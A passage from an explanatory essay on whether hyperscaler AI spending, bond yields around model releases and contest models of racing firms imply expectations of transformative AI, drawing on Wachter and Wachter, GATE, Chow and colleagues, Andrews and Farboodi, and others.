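The left side is the extra output from one more dollar of capital. On the right, *r* is the required return and δ is the fraction of the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. For AI, Wachter and Wachter set these at 15% and 25%, so the last dollar invested must produce 40 cents of output a year. Solving the equation for *K* shows that the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, firms should own twice as much AI capital.

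Wachter and Wachter then reason backwards from the spending:

1. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. Their actual and forecast capex from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion.
3. Some of this replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest enlarges the stock. If the stock grows 2.7-fold to about $1,667 billion, the companies spend $155 billion on replacing old equipment, $1,047 billion on expansion and $1,250 billion on three years of replacing the larger stock. These add up to $2,452 billion.
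4. Because the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, AI productivity must also have risen 2.7-fold.

The required return cancels out in the last step, so the result is the same whether investors want 10% or 20%, as long as that figure hasn't changed. The result does depend on the estimate for 2027 capex. If capex that year only matched the 2026 forecast, the same calculation would give a 2.4-fold jump. Wachter and Wachter find that a longer average life for AI capital, with 15% wearing out each year, would reduce the jump to 2.2-fold, although they prefer their higher estimate.

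A jump of this size adds about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Larger gains require further jumps, and Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI productivity, compared with before the boom | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 8.0% | 5.4 points |
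| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.0% | 19.7 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 38.7% | 58.2 points |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the top scenario, but its abstract and results give 58. The AI sector starts at 3.1% of output, so multiplying it by 2.7 adds about 5% to the economy, and multiplying it by 19.5 adds about 57%. Only the 2.7 multiple comes from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents maximum uncertainty. The figures of 20 and 58 points therefore show what would follow from more jumps and are not evidence that the jumps will happen.

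Some executives publicly forecast a much larger change than even the current level of capital spending implies. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Wachter and Wachter value this at $52 trillion of output a year by treating it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000. Reaching that would take about three more jumps after the first.

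### If the last dollar does not break even

The 2.7-fold figure depends on the last dollar invested having a net present value of exactly zero. If managers are too optimistic, the calculation measures their mistake and not the technology. Wachter and Wachter accept this. In that case, they write, customers would refuse to pay for more AI, share prices would fall, some borrowers would default, and companies would cut investment. The extra GDP would then shrink or disappear.

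Competition could also invalidate the assumption, since each company may be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. Wachter and Wachter test the extreme case, in which every company invests as though it will be the only survivor. The implied jump then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each company's spending still implies a large jump, but their beliefs can't all be true.

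Companies may also be buying capacity for an improvement that hasn't happened yet. In the full version of the model, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump next year raises the best amount of capital today from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, even though current productivity is the same. By the same formula, a 50% chance of a nearly fivefold jump would justify the entire expansion that Wachter and Wachter attribute to a boom that has already begun. They avoid this problem by assuming that before 2028 companies saw almost no chance of another jump, which they admit is unrealistic. Spending alone can't show whether AI has already become more productive or companies only hope that it will.

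The true jump could also be larger than the estimate, because cautious managers, or companies that hold back capacity to keep prices high, would invest too little.

The model also assumes that AI output keeps its value however much of it there is, because it adds the output of the two sectors together as if they were the same good. In reality, a large increase in the supply of AI could push its price down, especially if people also need more physical goods to make use of it. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that such limits could stop AI-led growth and treat them as one reason why further jumps might not come. But a falling price could also reduce the return on capital that companies have already bought, which seems the more serious problem for investors.

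### Acemoglu's task-based estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in 2024 by starting from the work AI could do. According to Wachter and Wachter, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that he expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over the same period. GDP can rise by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment.

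In its simplest form, a task-based estimate multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will take on, measured by cost, by the average saving on that work. If AI takes on 5% of the work and makes it 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%. Sceptics and optimists disagree about the size of the share and the saving. To get a gain of 7%, AI would have to do ten times as much of the work at the same saving, or a smaller multiple at a larger saving.

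This kind of estimate goes out of date as AI improves, because the share of tasks and the savings both depend on what current systems can do. Multiplying the two also leaves out new kinds of work and any faster progress in scientific research. Wachter and Wachter note that even task-based studies with more recent data, such as Yotzov and colleagues' 2026 analysis of firms, imply much smaller gains than the investment implies. Potlogea and Ho criticise confident sceptics more broadly, arguing that standard growth models produce large accelerations in growth when AI can do the work of people.

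Investors could make money even if Acemoglu's estimate is right. Suppose a company replaces work that cost $100 with AI that costs $86. The economy gains only the $14 saved, but the AI seller receives $86. In the example above, 5% of the American economy is about $1.6 trillion of work, and a 14% saving on it is about $220 billion. Customers would still spend the other $1.4 trillion on the work, and part of it could go to AI companies. Sellers could therefore collect the $770 billion they need with little gain in productivity, but only if AI replaced a lot of labour at prices not far below wages. If AI mostly helps people work a little faster, customers would probably pay much less.

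### Why GATE recommends far more investment

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model that starts from future automation and works out how much investment it would justify. *GATE* (2025), the paper describing it, sets out three linked parts:

- Money buys chips and pays for research. Better chip designs make only new chips more powerful, while better software improves every chip already installed.
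- Computing power automates work. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model makes the same additional share of tasks automatable, up to all of them. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers" that do those tasks.
- Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

The model also includes bottlenecks. Tasks depend on one another, so cheap AI in some of them raises output less while people still do the rest. Expanding the supply of chips quickly is also expensive. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the present value of household consumption.

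Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, report that its best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 65 times the five companies' capex for the year. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. At a discount rate of 8%, one year's $50 trillion received ten years from now is worth about $23 trillion today, so reaching automation one year earlier could justify a very large investment.

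Unlike the planner, a company can't collect every benefit that its research creates. The GATE paper acknowledges that the planner's view could cause a "substantial upward bias" for this reason, and it offers an option that makes research look less rewarding to the planner. When Potlogea and Ho reduced the apparent reward tenfold, the recommended investment for 2025 barely changed. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks had a bigger effect, and the two changes together brought recommended investment down to about 15% of world output. That is still around forty times what the five companies spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons for the gap, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the cost of robots for physical work, but they say they can't identify the main one.

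Potlogea and Ho treat the result as modest evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But the gap between modelled and actual investment may reflect the model's assumptions more than underinvestment. By default, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same assumptions about automation produce both the growth and the investment, so anyone who rejects the growth forecast has good reason to doubt the investment figure. Two of those assumptions are particularly strong: that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, and that software alone can replace people in all of them, including physical work. In its launch post for *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI gives the share of output going to AI in the default run as an example of an unrealistic result and advises against reading the outputs as precise predictions.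 It also says the outputs are not its own forecasts.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of technology but found several omissions. He noted that the planner's choice would match that of a well-functioning market, apart from the benefits of research that spill over to others. Real markets also have taxes, subsidies and races that may push companies to invest too much. Golub questioned whether society invests too little in AI research, since companies also ignore harms to others, such as weapons or biological hazards that people lose control of. He saw an important weakness in GATE's fixed assumption about how much people and AI depend on each other, because that relationship is likely to change as AI improves. GATE is too cautious in other ways, such as leaving out AI's effect on research outside computing, which could make growth even faster.

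Actual investors are betting on something much smaller than full automation. The $770 billion a year that customers would have to pay by 2028 is about 1.5% of what the world's workers earn. AI companies could reach that figure without automating most work, but unlike GATE's planner, they would have to collect the money from customers within a few years.

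## Do market prices show that investors expect transformative AI?

The hyperscalers' spending reflects what their managers expect. Economists have looked for signs of what savers with no part in the build-out expect in the interest rates on government bonds. A US Treasury bond pays the same whether or not AI companies succeed. But someone who expects to be far richer in ten years, or dead, has less use for money then and should want a higher return before lending it.

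A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until its final payment. When investors pay less for the same promised payments, the yield goes up.

### Why growth and extinction would both raise interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post in January 2023 and expanded it that November into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Lending a dollar means giving up what it would buy now for 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the real interest rate. People are content with the amount they lend when the two are worth the same to them:

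u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who already consumes C, and E is the average over possible futures. ρ is time preference, the rate at which people value next year less simply because it is later. δ is the yearly chance of human extinction, which matters because lenders who die before they are repaid gain nothing from the loan.

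Suppose that a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about γ%. Economists call γ risk aversion. If growth follows a bell curve with mean *g* and variance *v*, the condition becomes, to a close approximation,

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²v

With time preference at 1%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk or uncertainty, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI gives 31%.

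Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad year. If γ is 2 and growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. If AI widened that spread to 10 points, the term would lower the rate by 2 points. AI could therefore reduce interest rates if people expected it to enrich them on average but thought it might also ruin them.

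The symbol δ can also include the chance of an economy so abundant that savings lose their value, as they would after extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call these two outcomes "bliss" and "doom" in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an early version of their paper on bond markets.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that money will stop mattering within ten years. If the yearly chance, δ, is constant, the probability that money still matters after ten years is e^(−10δ). Setting this to 0.8 gives a δ of about 2.2%, which raises the ten-year yield by about 2.2 percentage points. At a yield of 2%, a bond that pays $100 in ten years sells for about $82. With the added risk, investors would pay only about $65.50, a yield of 4.2%. The price would be the same whether they thought money might stop mattering because of a catastrophe or because of great abundance.

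### Low rates and their two readings

At the end of 2022, the thirty-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%, up from below zero in March. Chow and colleagues asked what the rate would have been if investors had believed a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which implied roughly a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year.

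In their model, the thirty-year rate was 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's forecast. Since 2.8% was already above the actual rate, the increase of about three percentage points is more informative than the level. Shorter timelines raised the rate much more, by 6.5 points for a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 and by 13 for a 50% chance by 2027. None of the real rates in their data had ever exceeded 5%. Assuming that AI would certainly cause extinction, or certainly wouldn't, changed the result by only half a point. This is because a bond payment is worth little to someone whose income has been growing by 30% a year, so abundance in the model lowers the value of bonds almost as much as extinction does.

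Chow and colleagues' argument depends on interest rates following growth expectations. To test this, they combined surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries with ten-year interest rates, adjusted for the risk of government default. In the November 2023 version of their paper, which they labelled preliminary and have since revised, a country whose expected growth was one percentage point higher had a real rate about 0.6 points higher on its inflation-linked bonds. The difference was only about 0.2 points on nominal bonds, after subtracting forecast inflation. When they compared changes in growth forecasts with changes in rates, the effect averaged about 0.5 points.

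The relationship is statistically clear, but growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and none of these countries expected growth anywhere near 30%. If rates still rose by half a point for each extra point of growth at that scale, which is a big assumption, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 14 points. That is half as much as the simple formula predicts, but it would still be obvious.

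There is less evidence on extinction risk. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how it affects interest rates, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less in the future when they may not live to see it, but they don't show that bond investors would notice a threat to everyone.

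Chow and colleagues offer two readings of low interest rates. Investors may be right that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they may be badly underestimating it. Chow and colleagues lean towards trusting the market, because anyone who knew better could profit by betting against government bonds. They estimate that if long-term rates were three percentage points too low, investors could collectively make at least $1 trillion from that bet.

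The bet is less attractive than this sum suggests. It pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, and it could lose money for years before then. Someone who expects sudden extinction has no reason to make it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge these risks, but reply that such a person should still borrow at today's rates and spend the money now. Few people can borrow for thirty years at close to the Treasury's rate, so it is hard to rule out that the market is mistaken.

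Rates have not been especially low since then. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that long-term Treasury yields averaged around 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, though that figure includes compensation for inflation. In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The smaller boom that Wachter and Wachter infer from capital spending, about 5 points of extra GDP by 2030, would be hard to detect in interest rates because it adds only about one point a year to growth, which other influences on rates could easily hide.

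### The objection that growth is not one thing

The formula treats consumption as a single quantity, so people who have more of it always value an extra dollar less. The writer Nicholas Decker disputes this in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth brings both more of the same goods and better or new ones. If AI mainly improves what a dollar can buy, a dollar may be worth more in the future, and people would save more. A sixty-year-old who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing has a good reason to save for it. Interest rates could then fall as transformative AI approached.

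Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, citing Philip Trammell's work on new goods. They describe a similar exception, in which people care only about how much they consume compared with others. If everyone became ten times richer, nobody would feel better off, so nobody would have a reason to spend more beforehand.

Both exceptions concern growth and don't affect the extinction term, so low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon than that they don't expect abundance.

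### What bond yields did when new models came out

Interest rates also respond to inflation, central banks and government borrowing, so their level is a crude measure of beliefs about AI. Andrews and Farboodi instead study how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after, because news of a model often leaks before its release.

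Yields fell, on average by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for the rest of the six weeks. Yields also fell on corporate bonds and on Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with inflation.

Thirty releases are a small sample, and plenty of other news affects bonds. Andrews and Farboodi used three methods to check whether the pattern could be chance:

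- They drew random dates in place of the real ones, 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how often the random dates produced as large a change.
- They kept the release dates but slid the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for one company's release prompting another's, but they had to leave out releases after early July 2025.
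- They ranked the releases by how far forecasts of AI progress moved and by how far yields moved, and checked whether the two rankings agreed.

For the rankings, and to tell good news from bad, they used Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. On one question, users predict when a single system will first pass a demanding set of tests that includes robotics. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence of an effect.

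| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each way | Random dates, 30 days each way | Shifted yields, 15 days each way | Shifted yields, 30 days each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all 30 releases together is moderate at best, and weaker over the longer window. The falls around good news are much harder to attribute to chance. The ranking test supports this over the shorter window (corrected p = 0.003) but shows no reliable effect over the longer one.

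Andrews and Farboodi also looked for other causes. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude model were released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. Removing any one release date left the results similar, but removing certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant. Controlling for economic news and stock-market volatility didn't remove the effect at long maturities. The overlap between releases is harder to deal with. There were 16 release dates in 2025, so every trading day that year falls within 30 trading days of at least one release, and the method can separate the effects of different releases only by assuming that they add up.

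Yields fell on good news but, oddly, didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average even around the 13 disappointing releases. This is weak support, because nearly all of the movement came in 2022 and 2023. Forecasters have since put the probability above 95%, which leaves it little room to rise.

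### How Andrews and Farboodi changed their conclusion

The July 2025 version covered 15 release events from 2023 and 2024, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that releases had led investors to lower their growth expectations, their estimate of existential risk, or both, and that recent models "may have fueled pessimism". By September 2025 they had changed the title to a question, but they still interpreted the declines this way using a simple model of the economy.

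The July 2026 version has twice as many dates, leaves out DeepSeek, and separates good news from bad. It still argues that investors take transformative AI seriously, but it now says that what the falling yields mean depends on the model of the economy, and that its data can't show which model is right.

The paper's own estimates give a good reason to doubt the pessimistic reading. If lower growth expectations explain the whole fall in yields and γ is 2, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points, most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. If a lower chance of doom or bliss explains the whole fall, that chance dropped by a total of 2.93 points a year. Before ChatGPT came out, investors would have had to believe there was at least a 2.9% chance every year that money would stop mattering. Both totals are hard to believe,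 although other news between releases might have pushed investors' beliefs back up.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields could also fall because AI makes some people richer and others poorer. Caleb Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, Andrews and Farboodi explain, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may gain nothing or lose wages. They expect to be poorer, so they save more and accept a lower yield. (A different model in Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, has households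 competing for wealth, which raises rates before AI arrives.)

Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the people who expect to become very rich would have the most influence. The disagreement comes down to whether those people also set the price of government bonds. If they do, they will sell bonds or borrow to spend more now, and yields will rise. If something prevents them, such as limits on borrowing against uncertain future gains, yields can fall even though the economy as a whole is expected to boom.

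Ricardo Caballero's 2026 account instead starts from the fact that wealthy households save a larger share of what they have. When AI news makes them richer, they save more and put some of the extra savings into safe bonds. The resulting savings glut keeps interest rates low, which helps sustain high share prices and more AI investment. This explanation doesn't require anyone to expect lower consumption.

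Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think that AI may make US government debt safer. Their article, The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, uses Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion on mandatory programmes such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would instead leave the government with much more money to pay its lenders. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4%, even after allowing for higher interest rates.

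They equate this with a fall in yields of about 70 basis points, though the same article also gives 101. Yields fell by 9 basis points on average around the 17 releases they examined. If each release had that effect, all 17 would imply 0.15 to 0.2 points of extra growth a year. This is far more plausible than the collapse in expected growth that the pessimistic reading requires, but it is nowhere near transformative. If Kung, Lustig and Paron are right, bond investors may be reacting to AI's benefits for the government budget without expecting AI to transform the economy.

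Their explanation has weaknesses too. Congress could spend the windfall, much as the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 helped use up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi also find that the price of insurance against an American default mostly didn't respond to model releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened around good news, but it didn't. Neither test is decisive, because investors may worry more about inflation than default, and good AI news could make some companies safer at the same time.

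A common argument is that companies that expect AI to be profitable should borrow to build more of it, which would push interest rates up. This effect probably exists, given how much the hyperscalers have borrowed, but rates fell around model releases, so other influences seem to have been stronger then.

### Open-weight models had the opposite effect

Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 model releases from late 2022 to August 2025, of which 23 were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run the models. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points within 15 trading days of the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 basis points around the open ones. The effect across all releases was close to zero.

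The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from Chinese companies, but neither fact explained the difference. Whether forecasts of AI progress had moved earlier or later didn't matter either. That is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's result, although his sample mixes open and closed models. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results were similar after adding Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models, but Björkegren's sample includes many more open releases.

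If Björkegren is right, bond investors care about more than how capable AI is becoming. A closed model might direct more of the gains to a few companies and their shareholders, which fits Maresca's and Caballero's explanations. An open model lets many businesses build their own AI tools, and their borrowing could push yields up. The government-debt explanation fits less well, since productivity growth should raise tax revenue whether or not a model is open. But closed and open releases could also have coincided with different kinds of news, and 47 events are too few to rule that out.

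### Why share prices are no clearer

Chow and colleagues give several reasons to distrust company valuations as evidence, even though Anthropic's $1.1 trillion valuation may seem better evidence than a small change in bond yields. Shares would be worthless if AI caused human extinction, so they can fall because investors expect powerful AI. The companies might not keep the profits, either because they have promised to give some away or because governments take them. The eventual winner may also not be publicly traded. This is less of a problem now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed, but OpenAI is still private.

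Even if AI is safe and profitable, faster growth can lower share prices. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at an interest rate that rises with growth. If dividends grow at *g* forever and risk is ignored, the price is the next dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Using the earlier formula for *r*, without extinction or uncertainty, this is

price = dividend / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

If γ is 1, growth doesn't affect the ratio of price to dividend. With time preference at 3% and γ at 2, raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers the price from 20 times the dividend to about 14. With γ at 0.5, the same change doubles the price from 50 times the dividend to 100. Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1. The formula describes the stock market as a whole. An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, but the higher discount rate would still reduce their value today.

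Investors might also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. Andrews and Farboodi attribute an argument of this kind to Andrew Chen's 2026 paper *Hedging the Singularity*. Suppose an AI share will be worth $200 if AI takes over an investor's job and $50 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The share's expected value is $125. But if an extra dollar matters one and a half times as much to someone who has lost their job, the share is worth $140 to that investor, ignoring interest. Fear of AI therefore adds to the price. The same fear may lead people to buy safe bonds, which could also explain falling yields.

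Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved in a consistent way around model releases. This is slight evidence against explanations in which good AI news makes shareholders much richer, though share prices are so volatile that a real effect could be hard to detect.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation has consequences beyond the bond market, which researchers could look for around future releases.

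| Explanation for falling yields | What else should happen after good AI news |
|---|---|
| Investors expect less growth | Professional forecasts of long-run growth fall |
| Wealth shifts to asset owners (Maresca) | People who mostly hold safe assets expect lower wages and spend less |
| A savings glut (Caballero) | Wealthy households save more, and share and bond prices rise together |
| Safer government debt (Kung, Lustig and Paron) | Treasury yields fall further than those of equally long corporate bonds |
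| Insurance against AI (Chen) | The shares that rise most are those that would do well if AI displaced workers |

Models released since December 2025 provide a fresh test, because researchers could not have chosen their methods to fit them. An open-weight model that clearly led the field would be especially useful. If yields rose around its release, Björkegren's result would be harder to dismiss as a side effect of open models lagging behind.

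Chow and colleagues would also like investors to trade assets whose payments depend on long-run GDP. Suppose a government sold two thirty-year bonds, one whose payment grew with the economy and an ordinary inflation-linked one. News that raised the chance of extinction would lower both prices by the same proportion, while news of faster growth would raise the price of the GDP-linked bond relative to the ordinary one. Comparing the prices would show whether investors were becoming more hopeful about growth or more worried about survival, which today's bond yields can't do.

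## Why might firms spend more than the expected profit justifies?

Bond yields give no clear sign that savers expect transformative AI, yet the hyperscalers are spending as though AI will earn them a lot of money. Wachter and Wachter treat that spending as a forecast, partly because companies investing on this scale risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The inference is weaker if each company is spending to beat the others. The companies could then together spend more than they will ever get back, even if each is acting sensibly.

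### A contest for a prize

Economists model this situation as a contest, in which rivals all pay to compete and only some of them win. Suppose a market is worth 100 to whoever wins it, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one firm spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the first firm expects to make

100 × x / (x + y) − x

Each of the two firms does best by spending 25. Spending one more unit would raise a firm's chance of winning from 50% to just under 51%, which is worth slightly less than the unit costs. Each firm expects to win 50 on average, leaving an expected profit of 25 after its spending.

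Both firms would do better if they agreed to spend only 10 each, which would leave each with an expected profit of 40. But a firm that broke the agreement and spent 22 would expect about 47, so neither can trust the other to keep it. The problem gets worse with more rivals. Four firms spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total, competing for the 100.

So far every firm expects a profit. That changes if the loser also forfeits something it already owns, such as an older business worth 50. Winning is now worth 150 more than losing, so each of two firms spends 37.5. Each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50, which averages to a gain of 25, so after its spending it expects to lose 12.5. It competes anyway because it would lose the whole 50 by staying out.

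| Contest | Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects | Expected result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 2 | 25 | 50 | +25 | 0 |
| One prize of 100 | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | +6.25 | 0 |
| Two prizes of 50, at most one per firm | 4 | 14.6 | 58.3 | +10.4 | 0 |
| One prize of 100, losers forfeit 50 | 2 | 37.5 | 75 | −12.5 | −50 |
| One prize of 100, losers forfeit 50 | 4 | 28.1 | 112.5 | −40.6 | −50 |

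In the last row, the firms spend more than the prize is worth, and none of them has made a mistake.

Goswami (2026) goes further in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calling heavy AI investment the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning the best choice whatever its rivals do, because falling behind threatens a firm's existence while overinvesting only costs money. The contest model doesn't support this, because a firm whose rival had already spent 150 would do best to spend nothing and accept the loss of 50. Fear of losing an existing business can justify a lot of unprofitable spending, but not an unlimited amount.

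### How well the AI market fits the model

The hyperscalers face a realistic threat to their existing businesses. Alphabet's main advertising business brought in $82.0 billion of its $127.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and a rival's AI assistant could draw people away from its search engine. Cloud companies could also lose customers to whichever provider has the best AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud capex as partly defensive for this reason, and warns that defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns little. Anthropic and OpenAI have no large older business to protect, so the plain contest describes them better.

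A lead in AI doesn't last long. In the model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), one developer's progress reduces the value of the models its rivals have already built. If firms have to compete for the lead again whenever the technology shifts, their combined spending can equal the entire value of the prize, as *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows for two firms.

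AI may have several winners, which can weaken the incentive to outspend rivals but doesn't remove it. With two prizes of 50 instead of one of 100, four firms spend about 58 in total instead of 75. If the firms divide the market in proportion to their spending, the incentive is as strong as with a single winner, because a certain quarter of the market is worth as much on average as a one-in-four chance of all of it.

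The fixed prize seems to me the model's least realistic feature for AI.

Data centres do useful work for customers, so some of the spending enlarges the market that the firms are competing for. A losing firm can also rent out its capacity, even to the winner. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they would recover part of their loss if it beat them, which should reduce their incentive to outspend it.

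*The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tries to measure the excess. It models firms competing for a few dominant positions and uses company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's numbers. It estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the level best for society, or about three times if demand responds less to price. At 1.5 times, roughly $250 billion of the $755 billion forecast for 2026 would be excess. *GATE* gave the opposite answer, but it models a single planner with no rivals. Which answer is closer depends heavily on how productive AI turns out to be.

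### Moving first or waiting

Fast-improving technology gives firms a reason to delay building, even when building now would be profitable. Suppose a data centre costs 100 today and will bring in receipts worth 150 if demand is strong or 70 if it is weak, with equal chances. Building now has an expected profit of 10. A firm that waits a year will know how strong demand is, and better chips will let it build the same capacity for 80. It will build only if demand is strong, for a gain of 70. At a 10% cost of capital, a 50% chance of gaining 70 in a year is worth about 32 today, roughly three times the value of building now.

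Preemption, or gaining by moving first, can make building now better than waiting. If a rival builds now and a latecomer can win only half of the receipts, the latecomer would receive 75 against a cost of 80, so it would never build. In this example, waiting is better only if a latecomer would still get more than about two-thirds of the receipts.

When both firms see an advantage in leading, each tries to invest slightly before the other. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that the leader may then invest so early that leading is worth no more than following. Firms can also delay investing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the economist Helen Weeds's comparison of such firms to marathon runners, who pace one another and put off the sprint until the course ahead clears.

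AI companies can make some purchases early and delay others. Globes' *ביל אקמן במכתב אופטימי לעתיד ה־AI* (2026) reports on an investor letter from Bill Ackman's fund Pershing Square, which relays an explanation from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He says a data-centre building needs money about two years before it opens but can last 30 years or more, while Amazon buys servers only months before using them. Building early and buying chips late protects a company's place in the market while leaving it time to see how demand develops. Long-term purchase commitments like Alphabet's give up some of that flexibility.

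AI's customers can wait as well, and they have less reason to race. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a theoretical paper whose author works at an AI investment firm, advises businesses to test AI early but delay committing to it. Customers who follow this advice would delay the revenue that the build-out needs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of frontier developers' haste comes from rivalry. In its model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months. Impatience for the prize and disregard for the risk imposed on rivals account for less than a tenth of the pressure needed to explain the faster pace, so the rest must come from the contest.

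That result depends on Gan's assumptions. Gan chooses the strength of the contest, rather than measuring it, so that developers put half their computing power into research in a scenario where racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were below about 12%, the other two motives would be enough to explain the same speed.

### Maresca's model of competing households

In Maresca's 2025 model, households also race, to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. The AI then takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls it. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. In the baseline, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Total labour stays fixed, while productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

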